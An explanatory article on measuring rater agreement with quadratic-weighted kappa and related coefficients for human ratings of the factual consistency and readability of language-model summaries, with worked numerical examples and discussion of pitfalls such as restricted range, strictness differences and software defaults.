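# Quadratic-weighted kappa and rater agreement on the factual consistency and readability of generated text

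## Rating generated text and checking whether raters agree

In human evaluation of generated text, people called raters read and score pieces of text, called items, that a language model has written. Raters often score two qualities. Factual consistency is the degree to which a source, meaning the document or evidence the text should follow, supports the statements in the text. Readability is how easily a person can read and understand the text. Raters disagree about both, so researchers commonly have two or more people score the same items and then calculate how closely the scores match. For scores on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, a common measure is quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. Researchers commonly report lower agreement on factual consistency than on readability, and this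 gap could have several different causes.

### Why people still score model output

Generated text that departs from its source still reaches a very large audience. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, described an analysis in which the cited source did not support about one claim in nine. Such errors can also affect what readers remember. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of an accident between a car and a pedestrian and then gave them a model's summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary remembered the accident less accurately than those who read an accurate one, even though both groups had watched the video.

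Researchers increasingly use another model, called a model judge, to score generated text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, tracked this change across 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human ratings fell from 51% to 43%. Yet papers with a judge were about 1.3 times as likely as other papers to include human ratings too, after Yang and colleagues allowed for year, task and venue, which suggests that judges are not simply replacing human raters. Human ratings now also serve to test the judge, though only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly used them this way.

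This test matters because a judge that agrees well with people on one quality can agree poorly on another. Yang and colleagues found moderately high correlations between judges and people for overall quality, but median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such pattern.) In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's correlation with the average of three human raters was 0.58 on an image-generation task and 0.16 on a task of making up acronyms. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. None of these figures concerns factual consistency, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that judges of clinical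 summaries perform poorly at detecting hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) and at assessing grammar and coherence.

In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on European executive decisions, scores from the judge DeepSeek v4-Pro correlated more strongly with human raters' scores than the raters' scores did with one another. The judge scored the best models too high and the worst too low, and the extra spread strengthened the correlation. A correlation can therefore rise while the scores become less accurate, including when both raters are human.

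Tests with a fixed answer key do not remove the need for human judgement either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) pointed out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead its benchmark index.

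### Two raters and one summary

Suppose a local newspaper prints an article about a library that has reopened after a flood, and a language model summarizes it in five sentences. Rater A and rater B each read the article and then the summary. Without consulting each other, they give the summary one score from 1 to 5 for factual consistency and another for readability. The article is the source, and the summary is the item. They score a hundred summaries this way, each of a different article.

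The raters use an ordinal scale, which means that the points have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. Rater A might lower a score from 5 to 4 for a misspelt name, but from 2 to 1 only if the summary gets the whole story backwards. Each rater also has a score distribution, which is how often that rater used each point of the scale. After a hundred summaries, Rater A might have given 5 for readability eighty times and never gone below 4, while Rater B might have used the whole range.

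With one set of scores, nobody can tell how much of a 3 comes from the summary and how much from the rater. A second set, collected independently, shows where the score depends on the rater, but it won't expose all of the noise, because people also disagree with themselves. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which 65% of users changed their rating when they saw the same item again after a short interval. Ratings at the extremes tend to be more stable than ratings in the middle. This evidence comes from research on recommendation systems, not generated text, but a rater hesitating between 3 and 4 on a summary is in much the same position. If one rater would not reliably give the same score twice, some disagreement between two raters is to be expected.

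### Exact agreement and chance agreement

The simplest way to compare the two sets is exact agreement, the share of items to which both raters give the same score. If A and B match on 70 of the hundred summaries, exact agreement is 70%. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, considers it a useful baseline because anyone can understand it, but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when raters use some scores far more than others.

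But some matches would happen by chance. Suppose two raters assign readability scores to 100 summaries at random, without reading them, and each gives a 5 to 80 summaries and a 4 to 20. Of the 80 that rater A scores 5, rater B also gives a 5 to about 64, because B gives that score 80% of the time. Of the other 20, both raters give a 4 to about four. They therefore agree exactly on about 68% of the summaries. If they instead score factual consistency at random, using each of the five points equally often, they agree on about 20%.

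Observed exact agreement of 70% on readability could be barely better than chance, while 45% on factual consistency could reflect a good deal of shared judgement. In that case, comparing only the raw percentages would wrongly suggest that raters share more judgement about readability.

Real data show the same effect. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, tested three people who were to extract details from research papers for a survey. The three matched the reference answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of single-answer multiple-choice questions, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was nearly the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52 respectively. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found an extreme case in a similar exercise. Their readers agreed perfectly on whether papers stated the raters' political orientation, but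 no paper in the sample stated it, so the perfect score didn't show whether the readers would have noticed if one had.

Exact agreement also ignores how far apart two ratings are. On a scale from 1 to 5, it counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Most people would want to treat those cases differently, and weighted coefficients do so.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores reflect differences between items rather than differences between raters. Validity is the degree to which scores measure the quality the researchers want to measure. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability but does not establish validity.

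In the library example, the model's summary gives 12 May as the reopening date, but the article contains no date. Because the sentence is smooth and the date is plausible, both raters miss the error and give 5 for factual consistency, so they agree perfectly on a score that is wrong. If rater A then rereads the article, notices the invented date and lowers the score to 3, agreement falls even though the scores have become more accurate.

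Raters probably make this kind of mistake together. Elangovan and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to take in. Polished prose would therefore bias both raters in the same direction, and their errors would not cancel out. In their view, a readability score should record an impression, but a factual check requires detailed inspection. Yet nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used impression-based scales to rate factual correctness and completeness. They were writing in 2024 about models of the ChatGPT generation, and more fluent successors would not reduce the problem.

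Instructions can also produce a shared error. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines may yield high agreement. If A and B are told to mark a summary down only where it contradicts the article, neither will penalize the invented date, because the article gives no date for it to contradict. Low agreement may reflect a sentence that can be read two ways rather than careless rating.

Similar problems arise with model judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the text may miss the errors that family tends to make. This is similar to the earlier example of the invented date.

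Evidence of validity has to come from outside the pair of raters. James suggests comparisons with external references and published examples of ambiguous cases. For the library summary, the obvious check is to look for each name, number and date in the article.

### How published studies set up and report their ratings

For a long time, most researchers did not publish rater agreement. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences, before today's large language models. The five-point scale was the most popular format, and the median number of raters was four. Fluency was the most common criterion, used 13 times, compared with four for readability and three for correctness. Only 12.5% of the papers with a human evaluation reported agreement. Most of the figures were between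 0.3 and 0.5, but they came from several different coefficients and are not directly comparable. Van der Lee and colleagues recommended publishing percentage agreement alongside any chance-corrected coefficient.

Reporting has improved since then, from a low level. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts, all of which used human evaluation. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement, which is 46% of the whole set. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2018, because the conferences and tasks differ and Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however little. Three was now the most common number of raters, and a fifth of the papers that gave a number had two, like A and B. The median sample size was 170. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, and side-by-side comparisons, Likert scales and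 numeric scales each appeared in a little over a fifth. About 30% of the papers explained how they settled disagreements, most often by majority vote, which cannot break a tie between two raters.

Papers report agreement figures more often than the details that would help a reader interpret them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Pro to extract information on 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers stated how researchers had recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Studies that evaluated model output documented less than studies that built datasets, even though the main claims of evaluation studies often rest on the ratings. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that researchers may have trained annotators without reporting it, so when a paper doesn't mention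 training, readers can't tell whether there was any.

Yang and colleagues found that human evaluators of summaries are increasingly asked to judge factual truth and the absence of omissions, and less often fluency. Raters reportedly agree less about factual truth than about fluency, and researchers seldom publish enough to explain why.

If A and B agree less on factual consistency than on readability, the cause may be the raters, the definition, the texts or the statistic. One rater may have checked the article less carefully. The instructions may not have specified whether a plausible but unsupported date counts as an error. The summaries may contain mistakes that are hard to find, or may all read so well that there was little to disagree about on readability. Or A and B may share as much judgement on one quality as on the other, and the gap may come from how the coefficient treats their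 score distributions.

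## Computing quadratic-weighted kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the original kappa in 1960, for raters who sort items into categories with no order, such as types of error. It compares the exact agreement two raters reached with the exact agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of items with matching scores. Pe is the share expected to match if each rater kept the same score distribution but gave the scores without regard to the items. Kappa is 1 when the raters match on every item, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

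In the earlier example, raters agreed exactly on readability 70% of the time, against 68% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.02/0.32, or 0.06. For factual consistency, they agreed exactly 45% of the time, against 20% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.25/0.80, or 0.31.

Because this formula uses only the matches, it ignores the size of a disagreement, just as exact agreement does. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data*, a handbook chapter, explains this geometrically. Each category gets its own axis, so the categories on a two-category scale are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared distance between them is 2. With more categories, the squared distance between any two is still 2, so a 5 is as far from a 4 as from a 1. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the average squared distance between the raters' scores to the average expected by chance. Placing the scores on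 a single line instead makes a 5 closer to a 4 than to a 1.

### Weights for small and large disagreements

In 1968 Cohen published a weighted version, which attaches a penalty to every possible pair of scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

Here w is the penalty for one combination of scores, such as a 5 from A and a 4 from B. O is the share of items with that combination, and E is the share expected by chance. The sums run over all 25 combinations on a five-point scale.

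*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) describes how to build the two tables. Each cell of the observed table counts the items that received a particular pair of scores, such as 5 from A and 4 from B. The matching cell of the expected table is the number of 5s that A gave times the number of 4s that B gave, divided by the number of items. Both tables add up to the same total, so the formula gives the same result with counts or proportions.

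Researchers mostly use either linear or quadratic weights. Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the distance between the scores, so the penalty is 1 for a 5 against a 4 and 4 for a 5 against a 1. Quadratic weights square that distance, which makes the penalties 1 and 16. Many descriptions divide quadratic penalties by the largest possible one, here 16. This doesn't change kappa, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, but it makes the penalties easier to interpret. With penalties scaled this way, a one-point disagreement on a five-point scale receives 15/16 of the credit for a match under quadratic weights and 3/4 under linear weights. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the formula gives the 1960 kappa.

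### A worked example with ten summaries

Suppose raters A and B score ten summaries for factual consistency:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They match on six of the ten, so exact agreement is 60%. Rater A used each of the five scores twice, so any score B gives has a one in five chance of matching a randomly chosen score of A's. Pe is therefore 0.20, and unweighted kappa is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

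Computing the weighted versions starts with the observed penalties. The raters differ on four of the ten summaries, by one point each time, so the average distance is 4/10 = 0.4. Since one squared is one, the average squared distance is also 0.4.

The expected penalty is the average over all hundred pairings of one of A's ten scores with one of B's. The quickest way to compute it is to find the average distance from each score B used to A's scores. For example, a score of 1 lies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points from the scores A used, so its average distance is 2 and its average squared distance is 30/5 = 6.

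| B's score | Times B used it | Average distance from A's scores | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Average over B's ten scores | | 1.52 | 3.6 |

Linear kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.52 = 0.74, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.6 = 0.89.

The same ten pairs of scores produced kappas of 0.50, 0.74 and 0.89. The observed disagreement was 0.4 each time, because every disagreement was one point wide. Only the expected disagreement changed, from 0.8 to 1.52 to 3.6. Quadratic kappa is highest here because quadratic weights penalize large gaps heavily, and random pairing would have produced many of them, while A and B had none.

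Published data follow the same pattern. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) includes two observers' ratings of a teacher on 35 aspects of classroom practice, using a four-point scale. The observers matched on 77% of the aspects and were one step apart on the rest. Unweighted kappa was 0.61, linear 0.68 and quadratic 0.77. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters judged how feasible seven mechanisms for governing AI systems were. They differed by one step on two of the seven, and the same three coefficients were 0.53, 0.63 and 0.74. Under a widely used set of verbal labels, 0.53 is "moderate" agreement and 0.74 is "substantial". The raters' instructions had specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, so the weights were at least not chosen because they gave the better label.

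A single large disagreement can pull quadratic kappa below linear kappa and nearly down to unweighted kappa. If B gives the second of the ten summaries in the example a 1 instead of a 4, exact agreement is still 60% and unweighted kappa is still 0.50. But the observed squared difference rises from 0.4 to 1.9, while the expected one rises only from 3.6 to 3.9, so quadratic kappa falls from 0.89 to 0.51. Linear kappa falls less, from 0.74 to 0.56. This matters for factual consistency because a single invented fact that one rater notices and the other misses can easily put their scores three or four points apart.

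### The same value from means and variances

Quadratic weights have a convenient property that linear weights lack. Nobody needs the 25-cell tables to compute the coefficient, because five summary figures are enough: the two raters' means, their variances, and the covariance between their scores. (The variance is the average squared distance of a rater's scores from that rater's mean. The covariance is positive when the two raters tend to go above and below their own means on the same items.)

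The average squared difference between two sets of scores always splits into these parts:

observed = var A + var B − 2·cov + (mean A − mean B)²

If the scores were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and everything else would stay as it was:

expected = var A + var B + (mean A − mean B)²

Subtracting the ratio of the two from 1 leaves

quadratic-weighted kappa = 2·cov / (var A + var B + (mean A − mean B)²)

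In the ten-summary example, A's mean is 3.0 and B's is 2.8. The variances are 2.00 and 1.56, and the covariance is 1.60. The formula gives 3.20/(2.00 + 1.56 + 0.04) = 3.20/3.60, which is 0.89 as before. These variances are calculated by dividing by n, the number of items. Most software divides by n − 1, and de Raadt and colleagues show that the squared difference in means must then be multiplied by n/(n − 1). Omitting this factor changes kappa in this example only in the third decimal place.

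In this form, the numerator grows when the two raters' scores rise and fall together. The denominator grows when one rater scores systematically lower than the other, and shrinks when both stay within a narrow band of scores, so that small disagreements lower kappa more. Quadratic weights also assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced. The handbook chapter on ordinal data advises against using them for purely ordinal ratings, because the difference between two such scores may be meaningless. Most researchers who publish quadratic kappa for a five-point scale assume equal spacing, whether or not they mention it.

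Statisticians call the same expression the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989 for checking whether two measurements of a continuous quantity reproduce each other. It is the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in mean or spread. For the ten summaries, the Pearson correlation is 0.906 and the factor is 0.981, so the coefficient is 0.889.

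With quadratic weights, weighted kappa equals the concordance coefficient for any pair of raters, so the two must be equally sensitive to an imbalance in the scores. However, in a table comparing agreement measures, James lists weighted kappa as highly sensitive and the concordance coefficient as only slightly sensitive. The identity is easy to miss because the two coefficients were developed in different fields.

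The third related measure is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters and leftover noise. This is very close to the definition of reliability. In 1973 Joseph Fleiss and Cohen showed that, as the number of items grows, quadratic-weighted kappa approaches the version of the intraclass correlation that treats the raters as a sample from a larger population and counts differences in their strictness as error. With many items, a quadratic kappa of 0.89 therefore means that roughly 89% of the variance in a single rater's scores reflects differences between the summaries.

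In the ten-item example, the intraclass correlation is 0.899, slightly higher than the kappa of 0.889. B's mean is 0.2 below A's, but the scatter in ten pairs of scores would typically produce a gap of that size even if B were no stricter than A. The intraclass correlation corrects for this scatter and attributes none of the gap to strictness, while kappa counts the whole gap as disagreement. The correction becomes negligible as the sample grows.

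A different version of the intraclass correlation ignores differences in how strict the raters are. In the teacher data from de Raadt and colleagues, it was 0.81 and the Pearson correlation was 0.83. Both were higher than the quadratic kappa of 0.77 because, as their table shows, the first observer gave the higher rating wherever the two differed.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between exactly two raters, but recent evaluations of generated text most often have three. The coefficient can be extended in several ways, and papers do not always make clear which one they used.

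Many researchers compute kappa for every pair of raters and average the results. *SHOE* (2026), which proposes a metric for systems that recognize how people interact with objects, used five raters and a scale from 0 to 4. Quadratic kappa for the ten pairs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, with an average of 0.590. With only two of the five raters, the paper could have reported a value as low as 0.51 or as high as 0.65, depending on the pair.

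Anthony Conger's 1980 version totals the observed and expected disagreement separately across all pairs of raters, then divides the first total by the second. Pairs whose scores vary widely therefore influence the result more than they do in a simple average. Fleiss's 1971 version changes the chance calculation instead. It pools all the raters' scores into one distribution and calculates how far apart two random draws from it would be on average. Fleiss designed it for unordered categories, but it also works with quadratic weights.

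Krippendorff's alpha also pools the scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. The "interval" setting squares the numerical difference, so interval alpha is the version that corresponds to quadratic kappa. Alpha also corrects for small samples by never pairing a pooled score with itself, which raises the expected disagreement slightly.

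Adding a cautious rater C to the ten summaries shows how much the choice matters. C gives 4 to the first four summaries and 3 to the other six. Quadratic kappa is 0.89 for A and B, 0.50 for A and C, and 0.44 for B and C.

| Method, with squared differences | Raters A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Average of the three pairs | 0.611 |
| Conger's kappa | 0.657 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.649 |
| Krippendorff's interval alpha | 0.661 |

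The three methods that divide once give nearly the same value. The average of pairs is lower because it gives full weight to the two pairs that include C, which have low values, even though C's narrow range means that little disagreement is expected by chance in those pairs. The choice of method alone could produce a difference of 0.05 between two papers.

The distance setting can have a larger effect. In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers classify twelve items and leave some scores blank. Alpha is 0.743 if the five values are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret without the distance setting.

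Missing scores are one of the main reasons to use alpha. Crowdsourced raters seldom score every item, but Cohen's and Conger's versions of kappa need each rater's distribution over the same items. Alpha uses all the pairs of scores within each item and drops items with only one score. An item with four scores carries twice the weight of an item with two. *TripleGrader* (2026), a web platform where people grade items from 0 to 10, uses a pooled coefficient that also allows the number of raters to vary, but each item contributes its average disagreement regardless of how many people graded it.

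The same platform uses Cohen's version when there are only two raters, so a team that adds a third rater midway through a project changes the chance calculation as well as the data. With quadratic weights the effect is usually small. For two raters, Cohen's expected disagreement includes the full squared difference between their means, and the pooled version includes half of it. The pooled coefficient is therefore lower unless the means are equal, in which case the two coefficients are identical, even if the raters' score distributions are otherwise quite different. Readers can convert one coefficient into the other if a paper also reports each rater's mean and variance.

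When two raters score every item on unordered categories, alpha corresponds to Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955 that works like Cohen's kappa but pools the two raters' distributions. James incorrectly describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to kappa in this case. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, note that alpha and pi become equal as the sample grows. For the ten summaries, unweighted kappa is 0.500, pi is 0.497 and alpha is 0.522. Repeating the same ten pairs of scores a hundred times, to make a thousand items, leaves kappa and pi unchanged but lowers alpha to 0.497.

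Hayes and Krippendorff think the difference matters. They argue that raters should be interchangeable, because the purpose is to learn whether other people would produce the same data. Cohen's chance calculation uses each rater's own distribution of scores, so it can give a higher kappa to two raters who use the categories at different rates than to two who use them alike. The argument for interchangeable raters is strongest for crowdsourced ratings. Keeping the distributions separate is easier to defend when the same two specialists score everything and the study will use their scores.

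### Confidence intervals

A coefficient computed from ten or a hundred summaries estimates the raters' agreement over all the summaries the model might write. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with it. A 95% confidence interval, for example, is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

The oldest method uses a formula for the standard error of weighted kappa, which Fleiss, Cohen and Brian Everitt published in 1969. They thought it needed about 200 items. In 1977 Cicchetti and Fleiss tested the formula by simulation in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, using 1,000 to 8,000 random tables for each condition. They used scales of three to seven points, and in some conditions gave the two raters opposite score distributions. The formula worked well once the number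 of items reached about twice the square of the number of points on the scale. That is about 20 items for a three-point scale, 50 for a five-point scale and 100 for a seven-point scale.

All the simulated raters scored at random, so the study shows only that the formula can tell some agreement from none. Hardly anyone doubts that two people who have read the same article will agree better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff call that test irrelevant to reliability, because the useful question is whether the disagreement is small enough to trust the data. A formula that assumes chance agreement can also give wrong results when researchers use it to answer that question. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the variance formula for Fleiss's kappa in SPSS and in one R package is not valid for confidence intervals, although researchers have used it widely.

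Bootstrap resampling gives an interval without using the formula. For the ten-summary example, a computer draws ten summaries at random from the ten, allowing repeats, calculates kappa for that set, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate their own version of the bootstrap with five observers who rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The bootstrap put the probability that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, and the probability that it was below 0.70 at about 1%. Whether the data were good enough therefore depended on the standard chosen.

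Their procedure draws pairs of judgements. Pairs from the same article tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent will probably make the interval too narrow. Drawing whole articles is safer. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found substantial problems with the usual estimates and intervals in samples of realistic size. It obtained intervals with very nearly the right coverage from a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes.

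With only ten summaries, a jackknife can be done by hand. Leaving out each summary in turn gives ten values of quadratic kappa between 0.85 and 0.91, and a standard error of 0.06. The usual 95% interval is then 0.89 ± 0.12, or 0.77 to 1.01. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit of 1.01 suggests that ten items are too few for a symmetrical interval near the top of the range.

The lower end is even less trustworthy. Changing one of B's scores from 4 to 1 lowered kappa to 0.51, far below 0.77. The interval doesn't reflect this possibility because none of the ten summaries produced a large disagreement, and resampling can only reuse the disagreements already in the data. If such a disagreement occurs on one summary in twenty, a sample of ten will contain none about 60% of the time. In *Beyond Training*, with seven items, even a one-step change moved quadratic kappa from 0.74 to 0.87.

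Resampling items also does not show how well a different pair of raters would have agreed. A study needs more raters to estimate that, as the spread among the pairs in *SHOE* suggests.

Raters usually score factual consistency and readability on the same summaries, so anything unusual about the sample affects both kappas. The right interval for comparing them is therefore one for their difference, found by repeatedly drawing a set of summaries, calculating both kappas on that set, and subtracting one from the other. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, and readers can't work out the interval for the difference from them.

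### Unused scores and software defaults

Quadratic weights depend on the distance between scores, which some software can miscalculate when raters leave part of the scale unused. By default, *cohen_kappa_score* in the Python library scikit-learn lists only the scores that at least one rater gave and measures distance by position in that list. If neither rater gives a 2 or a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, the list is 1, 4, 5. The function treats these as a three-point scale, so the gap between 1 and 4 shrinks from three steps to one.

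The effect can be large and can go in either direction. In both cases below, rater A gives the same ten scores, and each rater gives four 5s, four 4s and two 1s.

| Rater A | Rater B | Kappa with the full scale | Kappa with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 5 5 5 4 4 4 4 1 1 | 5 5 4 4 4 4 5 5 1 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 5 5 5 5 4 4 4 4 1 1 | 5 5 5 5 4 4 4 1 1 4 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

In the first row, the raters agree about which two summaries are bad and disagree only between 4 and 5. In the second, they disagree twice about whether a summary is good or bad, which is much more serious, yet the default scores the second row higher.

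Listing all five scores in the function's "labels" setting fixes this. The same problem can arise in R, where the function described in R Documentation's *Cohen's Kappa and weighted Kappa for two raters* converts the ratings to factors, R's format for categories. By default, a factor includes only values that occur in the data. *TripleGrader* avoids the problem by fixing the scale at 0 to 10 in its formula. The variance form also avoids it because it uses the scores themselves.

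An unused score at the end of the scale does not affect kappa, because the remaining scores keep their spacing. An unused score in the middle can make kappa wrong, and it is most likely with small samples or long scales. The problem could also affect only one quality. If raters use 3, 4 and 5 for readability but only 1, 4 and 5 for factual consistency, the default gives the correct kappa for readability and a wrong one for consistency, so part of the difference between the two kappas comes from the software.

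## What moves the coefficient besides the quality of the rating

Quadratic-weighted kappa can change a great deal even when two raters judge just as carefully as before. Its formula divides twice the covariance of their scores by the sum of the variances and the squared gap between the means, so it depends on the spread of the scores and on how much the raters differ in strictness. It also depends on the length of the scale and on how researchers combine scores for several qualities.

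### Restricted range

Suppose a newer model writes the next ten summaries, and they read so smoothly that A and B give nothing below 4 for readability:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

This is a restricted range, in which nearly all items receive the same one or two scores. As in the first ten summaries, A and B match on six, and B is one point lower on three and one point higher on one, so the average squared difference is again 0.4. But quadratic kappa drops from 0.89 for the first set to 0.09 for this one.

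Kappa falls only because the squared difference expected by chance falls. This expected difference is the raters' variances plus the squared gap between their means. The variances drop from 2.00 and 1.56 to 0.16 and 0.24, and the squared gap stays at 0.04, so the expected difference drops from 3.60 to 0.44. The observed difference is still 0.4, so kappa is now 1 − 0.4/0.44, or 0.09. Other weights would not help, because when raters use only two neighbouring scores, every disagreement is one point wide and unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa are all 0.09.

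Kappa can fall quickly when the items are more alike in quality, even if the raters' errors stay the same size. Suppose each score is the item's true quality plus a random error, and the two raters are equally strict and equally error-prone. Kappa is then T/(T + E), where T is the variance in true quality and E is the variance of the errors. If kappa is 0.80 on a varied set of items, E is a quarter of T. If E stays the same but the standard deviation of true quality is halved, T is a quarter as large and kappa is 0.50. If the standard deviation is a quarter of its original value, kappa is 0.20.

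Better models can lower kappa even if the raters don't change. If a model's summaries are all easy to read but vary in accuracy, the narrow range of readability scores will lower kappa for readability but not for factual consistency. If nearly every summary is faithful to its source, kappa for factual consistency will fall instead.

The low value is still correct. A rated summaries 9 and 10 slightly less readable than the rest, while B did so for 6, 7, 8 and 10, so nobody could use these scores to tell which summaries are less readable. Kappa measures how reliably two people can tell a particular set of items apart, and these items are hard to tell apart.

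Kappa also becomes more sensitive to a single rating. If B had given the ninth summary a 4, as A did, kappa would have been 0.40 instead of 0.09. In the wider set, correcting B's score for the ninth summary raises kappa only from 0.89 to 0.92.

If one rater gives every item the same score, the covariance between the two raters' scores is zero, and so is kappa. For example, if A gives 5 to all 100 summaries and B gives 5 to 99 of them and 4 to the last, they agree on 99% of the summaries but kappa is 0. But if B also gives 5 to all 100, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

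A similar case appears in *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), where two instructors scored each of 55 drafts of student research proposals on 36 criteria. One criterion was whether the draft included its metadata. Every draft did, but one instructor misapplied the check and marked some of them down. The instructors' scores on this criterion matched for 80% of the drafts, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.10. Although students wrote these texts, the same arithmetic applies to text generated by models.

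### Strictness differences

Raters differ in strictness when one scores systematically lower than another. Suppose B ranks the summaries exactly as A does but always gives one point less. If A gives eight summaries 5 5 4 4 3 3 2 2, B gives them 4 4 3 3 2 2 1 1. Both variances and the covariance are 1.25, and the squared gap between the means is 1, so quadratic kappa is 2.50/3.50, or 0.71.

Now suppose A gives eight summaries a 5 and two a 4, and B scores each summary one point lower. The variances and the covariance shrink to 0.16, while the squared gap is still 1. Kappa is 0.32/1.32, or 0.24. The Pearson correlation is 1 in both examples because B's scores are always one point below A's. The same one-point difference in strictness lowers kappa by 0.29 when the scores are spread out and by 0.76 when they are bunched.

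*Exposía* contains two sets of scores that differ in strictness because the graders had different instructions. The instructors who graded during the semester had instructions to settle doubts in the student's favour, because grades were at stake. Those who graded the drafts again after the course had no such instruction. On one criterion, the choice of key literature, the later scores were on average 0.64 points lower on a scale from 0 to 2. The Pearson correlation was 0.35, so the two sets of scores rose and fell together to some extent, but alpha was only 0.03.

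Whether a difference in strictness counts as an error depends on how the researchers will use the scores. If A and B both score the output of two models, the one point by which B scores lower cancels out when the models are compared. But if A scores one model and B scores the other, that point looks like a difference between the models.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. This is one of two results, now called the kappa paradoxes, that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists judge whether joint damage has progressed in 46 pairs of X-rays and agree on 38. Kappa is 0.63 if they see progression in about 37% of cases, but lower if they see it in about 80%, even though they still agree on 38 pairs.

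The example with a restricted range becomes much more extreme if we add 990 summaries that both A and B score 5. The raters then match on 996 of 1,000 summaries, but kappa is 0.33. Adding more such summaries hardly changes kappa.

Rebecca Zwick in 1988 and Werner Vach in 2005 defended kappa's behaviour. Researchers usually want raters to agree on the rare category, such as the presence of a disease, and not only on the common one. Among the thousand summaries, A gave a 4 to two and B gave a 4 to four, but only one summary got a 4 from both. The 995 shared 5s are little evidence that either rater can recognize a summary that reads less well. This defence is especially strong for factual consistency, because a good model makes few errors and the purpose of the rating is to find them.

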